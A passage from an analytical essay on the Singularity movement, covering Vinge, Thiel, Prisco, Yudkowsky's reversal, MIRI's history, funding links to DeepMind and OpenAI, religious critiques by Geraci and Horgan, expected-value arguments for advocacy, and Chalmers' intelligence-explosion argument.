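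One reader of the blog disputed the figures, saying that average working hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008, and that pay had risen once benefits such as health insurance were included. Another argued that a more capable civilisation could deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic, which is a better reason for hurry than debt.

Thiel's claim also requires every future without a Singularity to be bad. Vinge (2007) had already described several futures without one in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for an audience interested in very long-term planning. He imagined the Singularity failing because nobody works out how to write the software. Large automation projects collapse so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop buying faster chips they can't use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would have allowed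 it to continue. By 2040, elderly nerds wander their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

He described three scenarios for what could follow. In A Return to MADness, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, the great powers point their arsenals at each other again, and environmental stress makes war more likely. In The Golden Age, population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In The Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and it recovers each time unless one of them kills everyone.

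The Golden Age is a good future without a Singularity, so if it is possible, Thiel's claim is false as he stated it. But Vinge found The Wheel of Time much more plausible, which leaves room for the weaker claim that good futures without a Singularity are possible but rare.

Vinge added a note for people who might come across the talk out of context, saying that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Someone who thought catastrophe more likely than the Singularity could have written the same note, for example by giving catastrophe 50 per cent, the Singularity 30 and everything else 20. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1998, Vinge had ranked the outcomes as if he were betting on them, putting a very abrupt Singularity first and a failure to master software second.

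Vinge gave a practical reason for taking the second possibility seriously. If events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm", planning for them is useless. Plans for the next few centuries can therefore help only if the Singularity does not happen, so they should assume that it does not. He recommended research on longer lives, because people who expect to be around in 500 years will care what the world is like by then. He also recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. For that reason, he wanted governments to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not aim to cut the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, at least tenfold.

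Vinge gave the talk as a science-fiction writer who thought people in his trade should always consider alternative outcomes. He more or less believed in the Singularity and was planning for the possibility that he was wrong.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence but no longer wants people to build it. In the 1990s he wrote that the only legitimate concern for anyone who had heard of the Singularity was how to get there as fast as possible. Prisco quotes the passage, from a book by Damien Broderick, in his Mindplex review. Yudkowsky thought then that people's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves, and that any problems after that were "not ours to solve". He called reaching the Singularity the "Interim Meaning of Life".

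By the time Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were working on "Friendly" AI, he had decided that they had to solve one of those problems themselves after all. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the institute, summarises the reasoning. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things an AI could pursue, so unless its designers take great care, a very powerful AI will pursue something else and essentially wipe out humanity in the process. Researchers therefore need a theory of how to give the first such AI goals in harmony with what people want. Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence at this stage, but only if it had such goals.

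In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Prisco was reviewing. They argue that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would almost certainly cause human extinction. They want an international ban on advancing towards it, enforced by inspections and, if persuasion fails, by military force. They would make it illegal to keep nine of the most powerful AI chips in a garage without official monitoring.

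Prisco calls this a U-turn and says he prefers the original Yudkowsky. Yet much of the original vision remains. According to a footnote Prisco found, life from Earth, including superhuman minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". Yudkowsky objects only to rushing into it and dying in the attempt. His hopes for the distant future have changed less than his prediction of what a superintelligence would do to people.

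He and Prisco disagree most about that prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have alien preferences and to use people's atoms for something else. Prisco agrees with them that nobody can impose human values on a much smarter being. But he thinks that any mind worthy of the name "superintelligence" will have a wider range of values than people do, with room for compassion. He admits that extinction is possible and compares it to the risk of a stranger shooting him when he goes out, which does not keep him at home. He anticipates the objection that a stranger's bullet would kill only him, and answers that a single person with advanced technology could also kill everyone, for example with a synthetic plague, and that a superintelligence might catch that person in time.

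The comparison is weak because Prisco has plenty of evidence about how often strangers shoot people but none about how often superintelligences destroy their makers. He also thinks of humanity's smarter successors as his grandchildren and believes it is people's "cosmic destiny and duty" to create them, though he agrees that the sudden extinction of people like him should not happen. Someone who does not see the machines as family will want much stronger evidence that they will be kind.

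### Does the position hold together?

The Prisco of 2012 was not a Singularitarian by Mark Plus's definition, which requires belief.

Prisco has a good claim to the label under the activist definition in the *Principles*. He plainly thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence, but it's less clear that he works towards it. He writes, organises discussions and runs the Turing Church, and none of this builds an AI. The *Principles* also calls a Singularitarian "a friend of the Singularity", and Yudkowsky specified that he didn't mean a friend of Singularitarianism, so spreading a set of ideas arguably doesn't count. But Prisco has also argued publicly against a ban on superintelligence, and if arguments like his succeed, people are more likely to build it. That is enough for at least a low score on Yudkowsky's scale of activism.

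Prisco has reflected on the Singularity, as Kurzweil's definition requires, and hopes that future technology will bring back the dead. The definition also requires understanding the Singularity, and Prisco fails that requirement if, as Kurzweil seems to have meant, nobody who doubts that the Singularity will come can understand it.

He can therefore consistently call himself a Singularitarian in the activist sense. Working for something unlikely could still be a waste of time, and simple arithmetic shows when it is.

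Suppose Anna, an engineer, thinks the Singularity has a 5 per cent chance of happening and values it as much as 1,000 years of her own working life. She believes a year of her work would raise the chance to 5.2 per cent. The expected benefit is the increase in the chance times the value, 0.002 × 1,000, or 2 years. The work takes only 1 year, so it is worth doing, even though she is almost 95 per cent sure that the Singularity will not happen and her work has only a 2 in 1,000 chance of making the difference.

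Suppose that Ben values the Singularity just as highly and is 95 per cent sure of it. So many people are already working on it that a year of his time would raise the chance only to 95.05 per cent. His expected benefit is 0.0005 × 1,000, or half a year, which is less than the year he would spend, so he should find something else to do. Anna has a better reason than Ben to work for the Singularity, although only Ben believes in it. The strength of their reasons depends on how much their work raises the chance, which with these values must be at least a tenth of a percentage point per year.

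The example assumes that a Singularity would be good. Suppose instead that Anna thinks a good one is worth 1,000 years of her work and a bad one would be ten times as terrible, at minus 10,000. The average value of a Singularity then depends on how likely it is to go well:

| Chance that a Singularity would go well | Average value of a Singularity | Expected benefit of adding 0.2 points to its chance | Worth a year of Anna's work? |
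|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 890 | 1.78 | Yes |
| 95% | 450 | 0.9 | Not quite |
| 90% | −100 | −0.2 | No, it does harm |

Anna could halve her estimate that the Singularity will happen, from 5 per cent to 2.5, and her decision would stay the same as long as her work still added 0.2 points. If she lowers her estimate that it would go well from 99 per cent to 90, she should stop. An advocate can therefore be very doubtful that the Singularity will come, but needs to be fairly confident that it would go well. Prisco's doubts in 2012 were about whether it would come, so they did not undermine his advocacy. His claim in 2025 that "everything will be fine" is a forecast, and his case for building superintelligence depends on it.

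The chance that the Singularity will happen matters a great deal to people who want to steer it. Suppose that someone else, Carla, can raise the chance of its going well from 90 per cent to 91. If there is a Singularity, that extra point is worth 0.01 × 11,000, or 110 years. If Carla thinks one has a 50 per cent chance of happening, her work is worth 55 years. At 5 per cent it is worth 5.5 years, and at half a per cent only about half a year, which is less than the year she spends on it. A campaigner for a ban is in a similar position, because a ban can remove at most 5 points of risk from a danger that has a 5 per cent chance of happening. So Yudkowsky needs the forecast more now that he opposes superintelligence than he did in 2000, when he advocated it.

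### When the chance is close to zero

Expected benefit is easy to abuse. Suppose someone asks Anna to spend her year on another cause, where her work has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, but success would be worth a trillion years of her work. The expected benefit is 100 years, fifty times as much as in her original plan. If she hesitates, the person can promise a bigger benefit. Almost any cause can beat almost any other this way, and the one with the most extravagant promise will usually win.

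The problem is mostly the probability. Anna can roughly check a claim that her work would add 0.2 percentage points by looking at how many people are working on the problem, what they have achieved and what they lack. But nobody has evidence that distinguishes a one in ten billion chance of helping from an equal chance of doing the same amount of damage. If both are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, however large the possible benefit. Anna should also compare each project with the best other use of her year, which might be curing a disease or bringing up a child, where the evidence is much better.

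There is no sharp line between a respectable 5 per cent chance and a hopeless one in ten billion. One sensible rule is to stop when we can no longer tell from the evidence whether the work would help or harm. An engineer working on a known obstacle may have good evidence for a small effect, but someone who wants to raise the dead with the science of a distant century has very little.

Prisco has that second ambition. When Goertzel asked how likely the Turing Church was to have a large effect on the world, he said he did not know, but called it "an experiment worth trying". He compared it to planting seeds that the planter may not live to harvest. That answer is reasonable for an experiment that requires little, and Prisco was giving his ideas away for anyone to adapt, but it would not be good enough from someone asking people to give up their careers.

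### Is "only a vision" a retreat?

Critics suspect that people turn to the vision when someone challenges the forecast. A person might announce that the Singularity is coming, then say it was only meant as an inspiring picture when a critic points to a missed date or a flaw in the argument, and later go back to predicting it.

Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of medieval castle. Its inhabitants lived in a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and withdrew under attack to a cramped tower on a mound, the motte. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao makes a related charge against believers in AGI, which he describes as a leap of faith that a series of mottes, modest claims that are easy to defend, will eventually add up to the bailey. He compares it to the belief that better and better aeroplanes will one day turn into a time machine.

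Rao needs to show that the general ability he has in mind differs in kind from everything AI can already do, but his comparison assumes it. The charge of retreat doesn't depend on the comparison, because a person can switch between vision and forecast to avoid criticism even if the forecast later turns out to be right.

Some people present the Singularity as a story, which no event could refute. *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (Danaylov, 2026) describes a conversation about it between Danaylov, who has done more than 300 interviews on the subject, and the philosopher Cadell Last. Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story* advertises a course with Danaylov on whether people need to rewrite the human story for this century's technology. Presenting the Singularity this way isn't dishonest, as long as nobody later uses the story as evidence of what AI will do.

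Prisco's doubt doesn't look much like a retreat. By 2012 neither Vinge's thirty-year deadline nor Kurzweil's 2045 deadline had passed, and Prisco raised his doubt in a friendly interview. If anything, he has since gone from doubting the Singularity to predicting that people will build superintelligence.

The usual defence is that a vision is honest if its holder states a probability and would act differently if that probability changed. Stating a probability is a good habit, but most of the people in this section don't do it. Prisco told Goertzel that he did not know the odds, and Thiel went no further than "may not". Vinge did better by ranking the outcomes by likelihood. He also described signs of failure that a reader can check for, namely increasingly spectacular collapses of software projects, followed by falling demand for faster chips.

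The other half of the defence needs correcting. In the example above, Anna's estimate could fall from 5 per cent to 2.5 without giving her any reason to stop, because her work would still add just as much. It would be unfair to call her vision a dogma just because she carried on. A better test is whether she would stop if she learned that her work made no difference, or that a Singularity would probably go badly. Yudkowsky changed course when he came to expect the wrong kind of superintelligence. In his interview with Horgan, he said that people who turn out to be wrong should just say "Oops" instead of looking for a way in which they were slightly right. He was talking about religion, but the advice also applies to anyone who predicted the wrong date for the Singularity.

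Scott Aaronson, who doubts that the Singularity is near, also let his estimate decide what he worked on. In *The Singularity Is Far* he wrote that people have a duty to give reasons for their beliefs that are "open to refutation and revision", and then gave his reasons for not spending his life on the Singularity. The main one was that there are vastly easier questions to work on, which is also why he doesn't spend his life on P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. A reader who thinks that AI can now answer those easier questions, or that they have since become easier still, can see which part of his argument to dispute.

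People also rely on forecasts in decisions unrelated to advocacy. Someone may call the Singularity only a vision, yet stop paying into a pension because they expect money to be meaningless by 2045. Comfort about death can also depend on a forecast. Prisco, who expects that some version of him will one day be with some version of the people he loves, told Goertzel that people who learn to think his way stop fearing death. Goertzel shares much of the vision, but he said he takes little comfort from the idea of such a resurrection when someone dies, because he has no strong opinion on how likely it is.

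## What the vision has motivated, and whether it works like a religion

People have founded institutes, given away money and chosen careers because of the Singularity, without knowing whether it would ever come. Historians and sociologists can study those effects without deciding whether the forecast is right. They can also examine the charge, which critics have made for decades, that belief in the Singularity is a religion for people who consider themselves nonreligious.

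### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, seven months after he published the *Principles*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records how the Institute reworded its mission:

| From | Mission, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
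| 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI |
| 2010 | Work out the theory of safe self-improving AI, build a research community around it, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one only "as necessary" |

The word "Friendly" was there at the start, so the Institute always had some interest in safety, but Yudkowsky was at first unwilling to let safety delay the work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had noticed the problem by 2001 and still meant to go ahead at full speed. If he had said "I'm not ready to write code," he would have lost the respect of other AGI researchers, and he had never emotionally believed that the Singularity could go wrong. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997, saw that it would have been lethal,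 and concluded that he had to stop until he knew how to do it safely.

He wrote this six years later, and people tend to make their conversions sound neater than they were. The Institute's conduct roughly fits his account. It launched Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, though partly because of technical difficulties. But in 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build AGI, its director of research, and the following year it supported his project OpenCog. Goertzel later rejected the Institute's view of the danger. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* he agreed that AGI might threaten human survival, but he had found no clear argument for the Institute's much stronger claim that AGI without a guarantee of safety would very probably end the human race.

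### The Summits and Singularity University

The Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Peter Thiel matched donations to it that winter, up to $100,000, and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. The Institute held the first Singularity Summit that May, a one-day meeting at Stanford University. Six more followed in the Bay Area and New York, the last in October 2012.

Two months later the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. The Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that their community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, and summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The sale also required a new name, to prevent confusion with the buyer, and the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) also explained the change by saying that researchers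 had told it they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". It said that its mission was unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the table above. Michael Anissimov, who had run its outreach, left in January 2013, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) then announced a shift away from "movement-building". The organisation at the centre of the Singularitarian movement made all these changes in about three months.

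Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research park in California, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reported in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that it ran nine-week courses for graduates and ten-day courses for executives, and that more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. He took this as dramatic proof of how powerful Kurzweil's ideas had become. It is good evidence that the ideas could attract sponsors, but weaker evidence that the applicants believed them. The courses also covered medicine, energy, law and finance, and people could have applied to study those subjects or spend a summer at NASA without expecting to upload their minds.

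### DeepMind and OpenAI

Several people have credited this circle with helping to start the companies that now lead the race to AGI. Much of this influence is well documented, but the largest claims about it are inferences.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Thiel invested about $2.25 million, the company's first significant investment, according to Business Insider, which cited the New York Times. Hassabis said he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he opened by remarking that the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, the two men met at the annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their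 first funder.

The account of the pitch comes from Hassabis himself, while the evidence for Yudkowsky's part is second-hand. The claim that DeepMind would have failed without either man is an inference. Hassabis spent a year preparing for one investor, so he would probably have kept looking for others, although very few in 2010 would have funded AGI research.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a donor to the Institute, also invested in DeepMind, though some accounts wrongly list him among its original backers. He corrected one of them in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had missed the first round, invested in the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

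Legg also knew the Institute's arguments. He joined the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, and one comment there appears to be his, because a reply addresses him by name. The commenter thought making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. He also thought people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. If the comment is Legg's, he had heard the case for waiting and rejected it two years before he helped found DeepMind.

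The main evidence that the vision helped motivate OpenAI's founding is a February 2023 tweet by Sam Altman, recorded in the newsletter Smoking Robot. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". As one of OpenAI's founders, Altman was in a position to know. But he was also needling a man who had accused the AI companies of endangering everyone, and he didn't say how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision, which could have been by inspiring the founders or by frightening them.

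The link to Anthropic is weaker. In 2011 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the company, joined a phone conversation about the Institute with Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities. Amodei therefore knew of the Institute's work ten years before Anthropic existed, but the call isn't evidence that the Institute influenced him.

Leaders of these companies still describe the vision in personal terms. In July 2026, Axios quoted Altman as saying of the Singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." He has a product to sell, so the remark is weaker evidence of his motives than a choice that required him to give something up would be.

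People who wanted to prevent a disaster also attracted money. TIME calls Yudkowsky one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. According to the EA Forum, MIRI had received almost $15 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy by June 2022.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Geraci's name for the vision is "Apocalyptic AI". His main sources are four popular books, two by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, with support from a handful of other writers. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation, and finds the same plot:

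| Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil forces make good people suffer. | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget, and mortal. |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned. | Evolution and technology will soon defeat the body's limits, and nothing can stop them. |
| God will establish a perfect new kingdom. | Intelligent machines and uploaded minds will inhabit a virtual world. |
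| The saved will receive glorified bodies and live for ever. | People will copy their minds into machines and live for ever. |
| The dead will rise. | Computers will simulate the dead so well that they live again. |

Kurzweil and Moravec are fairly open about this. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that we need a new religion. Geraci thinks commentators have missed how honest such remarks are. Almost all of these writers reject the God of the Bible.

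The parallels are close, but they can't show that Kurzweil got his hopes from Revelation. People everywhere fear death, so two groups may separately imagine similar ways to escape it. The plot is also loose enough to fit many other things, such as a charity's appeal for cancer research, which describes an enemy inside the body, a coming victory and the promise of longer life. And Geraci chose books that share the pattern, though he points out exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

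Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence. If religion shapes what people hope for from machines, people in a country with different religions should have different hopes. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature within them, which gave them a place in the story of salvation without promising people that their minds would be uploaded. This fits Geraci's theory, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion, and Geraci calls the work on Japan a tentative first step. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity.

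Comparing texts also can't show what readers believe. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. But he recruited them through a robotics website and similar places, where keen readers were probably over-represented, and a person can read Kurzweil without believing him. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

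Whether all this amounts to a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's, which defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits that definition, but so might much science fiction and an argument about the rights of apes. A definition that requires gods or worship would exclude nearly everyone Geraci discusses. Asking what the vision does for particular people is more useful. It gives members of Giulio Prisco's Turing Church meaning, fellowship and hope of seeing the dead again, which is most of what a church provides. An executive on a ten-day course probably gets business ideas instead.

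The religious explanation also fits the movement's history poorly. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* includes an argument, made to Metz, a reporter, that Kurzweil matches the picture of a technological religion much better than Yudkowsky does. Yet Yudkowsky set out to create a community worried about AGI and succeeded. If people had mainly wanted a promise of heaven, Kurzweil should have been the one who succeeded. Fear also attracts people to apocalyptic movements, so this doesn't refute Geraci, but it counts against the idea that comfort is the only attraction.

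### Horgan's charge, and Kurzweil's reply

John Horgan was the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil in front of several hundred people. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls reminding the audience that science had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. He also told them that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip, and that it was a bummer. Also in 2008, he wrote in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that engineers and scientists should help solve the world's problems instead of indulging in fantasies.

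He stands by that in 2025, but he no longer finds the "cult" funny. ChatGPT surprised him. Some of the world's richest men now believe in some version of the Singularity and have become close to President Trump. Following Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, he sees the movement as a mutant form of capitalism whose leaders want more brains, territory and life as well as money.

In 2008 Horgan thought the Singularity helped clever people escape from the world, but in 2025 he thinks it helps powerful people run it. "Cult" is a poor word for either accusation, because a cult normally has a leader whom the members obey. Horgan once assumed that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple, but later admitted that Yudkowsky is "no one's follower". The movement's best-known members also disagree about whether anyone should build a superintelligent machine.

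Horgan also says that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. That is too strong, because drugs that remove checks on the immune system now keep some people alive for years with melanomas that would once have killed them within months. His broader point still holds against Kurzweil, who claims that progress accelerates across many technologies. Slow progress in treating mental illness is a fair objection to that claim, though a much weaker one to a claim only about AI.

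Kurzweil answers the charge of faith with data. At the Summit he showed many slides of accelerating trends in computing and other technologies. According to Geraci, he thinks people doubt the Singularity because they picture history as linear when it is exponential. This is the right sort of reply, since anyone can check a chart, which isn't true of a revelation. But the charts can only show past trends, such as computing becoming cheaper for decades. A reader still needs other arguments to conclude that it will keep getting cheaper, that cheap computing will produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will make people immortal.

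### What a comforting origin can prove

The forecast could be true even if Geraci is right that people hope for the Singularity because their ancestors hoped for the kingdom of God, or if its admirers are merely escapist. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

The origin matters in a different way, because it affects how much anyone should learn from other people's belief. Suppose Dora gives a forecast a 10 per cent chance, then learns that a well-informed friend believes it. If the friend would believe it 60 per cent of the time when it was true and only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, Dora's odds are multiplied by six, from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, and she should now give the forecast 40 per cent. But if the forecast is so comforting that her friend would believe it half the time even when it was false, her odds go up by a factor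 of only 1.2, and she should give it about 12 per cent. The comfort makes her friend's belief very weak evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 10 per cent.

There are good reasons to check for wishful thinking here. Kurzweil, who is in his late seventies and wants to live for ever, forecasts the Singularity for 2045, when he would be 97. Even Yudkowsky, whose forecast is now terrifying, has hoped for something like heaven. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Becker's book, lists "perfect health" and immortality among Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity. The best evidence that such hopes can distort judgement is Yudkowsky's admission in 2008 that he had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed.

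Critics can also believe what suits them. Someone whose job or faith depends on people being special has a motive to think that machines will never match human minds. In both cases, the remedy is to judge the forecast by the arguments and measurements more than by who believes it.

### Whether the vision helps bring itself about

A forecast can come true partly because people believe it. Someone describes a future with superintelligence, an investor pays for research, talented people join, and their progress persuades the next investor. Thiel's investment in DeepMind and Altman's tweet are evidence that something like this happened.

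The vision has also reached the US Congress, which invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003. Geraci writes that advocacy "by Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending in the field. Kurzweil's testimony is documented, but we can only guess how much of the increase was due to him, because nanotechnology had many supporters who had no interest in living for ever. In 2007 a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the Singularity.

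Money and talent can only speed up what is possible. Nanotechnology received funding, but nobody has built tiny robots that merge human brains with computers. The Singularity Institute had the vision, donors and its own programming language, but it never built an AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI got much further, but they had far more computing power, and methods that university researchers had spent decades developing for other reasons.

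The size of the effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. If DeepMind would have found another backer two years later, Thiel's investment brought the laboratory forward by two years and the whole field by less, since other people were also working on AI. None of the evidence shows how large the effect actually was. Even so, enthusiasm is one of the causes of the past trends that people use to forecast AGI, and a collapse in enthusiasm could slow those trends down.

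People may also take up a vision and do the opposite of what its author wants. Yudkowsky spent two decades warning about AGI, and if Altman is right, he did more than anyone to hasten it. He has also lost his most famous donor, Peter Thiel. In a 2025 lecture, Thiel said that today's Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

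### Whether it distracts from present problems

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known argument that speculation about the future diverts attention from the present. He objected to "if and then" reasoning, in which a writer says that if some technology became possible, then it would have enormous consequences, but a few pages later drops the "if" and treats those consequences as though they needed attention now. Nordmann argued that people have a limited amount of concern and that imaginary problems use it up.

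Horgan gives the example of Altman, who was asked about climate change and answered that "once we have a really powerful superintelligence", dealing with it "will not be particularly difficult". By saying "once", Altman assumes that superintelligence will arrive, and he relies on a machine that nobody has built to solve a problem that people have today. Someone who believes him has less reason to cut emissions this year.

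This shows that the vision can serve as an excuse, but not how often anyone acts on it. In 2010, Geraci thought it was still unclear whether Apocalyptic AI would harm movements for social justice and the environment. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who take the Singularity seriously with similar people who do not, and see whether the first group gives less time, money or votes to present problems. Horgan's list of harms doesn't make this comparison. The energy used by data centres, for example, doesn't depend on whether their owners want superintelligence or advertising revenue.

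Advocates reply that the technology will eventually solve many of the problems critics say it distracts from, but that assumes the disputed forecast is right. A stronger reply is that some advocates' work is already useful. DeepMind, which Thiel helped launch, built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists now use it in research on diseases that people have today. Preparing for an unlikely danger can also be worthwhile, so Nordmann's warning applies mainly when people stop asking how likely the danger is.

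### The Singularity as a story

Nikola Danaylov, the interviewer who described Prisco's puzzle, thinks people should stop treating the future as a prediction. He read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Charlie Stross's novel *Accelerando* in 2006, and says the story in them, not the graphs, changed his life. He thinks facts are useless until people have a story to help them decide which ones matter.

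Danaylov admires Kurzweil but calls his account of history "creationism in scientific clothing", because it leads in a single line to a universe that wakes up, with humanity as the chosen species. He is equally hostile to the claim, common in Silicon Valley, that nobody can stop technological progress, which he calls a prison. He argues that if the future is a story, it is still "up for grabs", and people can write it themselves.

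His argument is useful against fatalism, which suits any company that wants no regulation. But a story can't make a technology possible or safe, so the people who tell it still need forecasts of which outcomes are possible.

Danaylov's main evidence is his own childhood in Bulgaria, behind the Iron Curtain. He says people used the same technology to build socialism in the East, democracy in the West, and fascism before both, so the big choices are ethical and political. This is a good example of how much people can decide about how to use a technology. However, all three systems built factories, railways and weapons, which suggests that people have less choice about whether to have a technology than about what to do with it.

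## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

The main argument that machines could set off an intelligence explosion is still Good's from 1965, that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good thought an explosion would then follow "unquestionably", but he left unstated that someone has to build the first such machine, that its successors have to keep improving by enough, and that the explosion happens only if nobody stops them.

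Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the steps out so that critics could say which one they rejected. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

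1. People will build AI before long.
2. Soon after that, someone will extend it to AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ appears, it will lead to AI++.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive in the end.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, and a general loss of interest.

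Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. An objection to an explosion in the next few years therefore does not refute his argument.

Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, denies that an ordinary computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers replied that his own argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. He also measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine with no inner life could qualify as intelligent.

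Whether human-level AI leads to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how people build it. If they use a method that they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls extendible, they can improve it a little more and pass the human level. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, since a more accurate copy is no smarter. Machine learning is extendible, and today's leading systems all come from it, so the step from AI to AI+ looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

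### The assumption that carries the weight

AI+ turns into AI++ through Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence always leads to another 10 per cent gain in the next generation, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent after 49 generations as they were at the start. But if each gain is half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

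The argument assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It plays the same role as the number k in Yudkowsky's account of explosions and fizzles. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over enough generations to reach AI++.

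David Chalmers offered little evidence for his thesis that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He argued that small differences in design ability already have large effects among people, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) identifies two problems with this example. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success is poor evidence of what the fiftieth generation of machines could achieve. The example also concerns design ability, while the thesis is about intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem strong enough that the example should be dropped from the argument.

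Chalmers thought that if anything prevented AI++, it would probably be a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to stop it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make another country more likely to build it first.

### Do good ideas run out?

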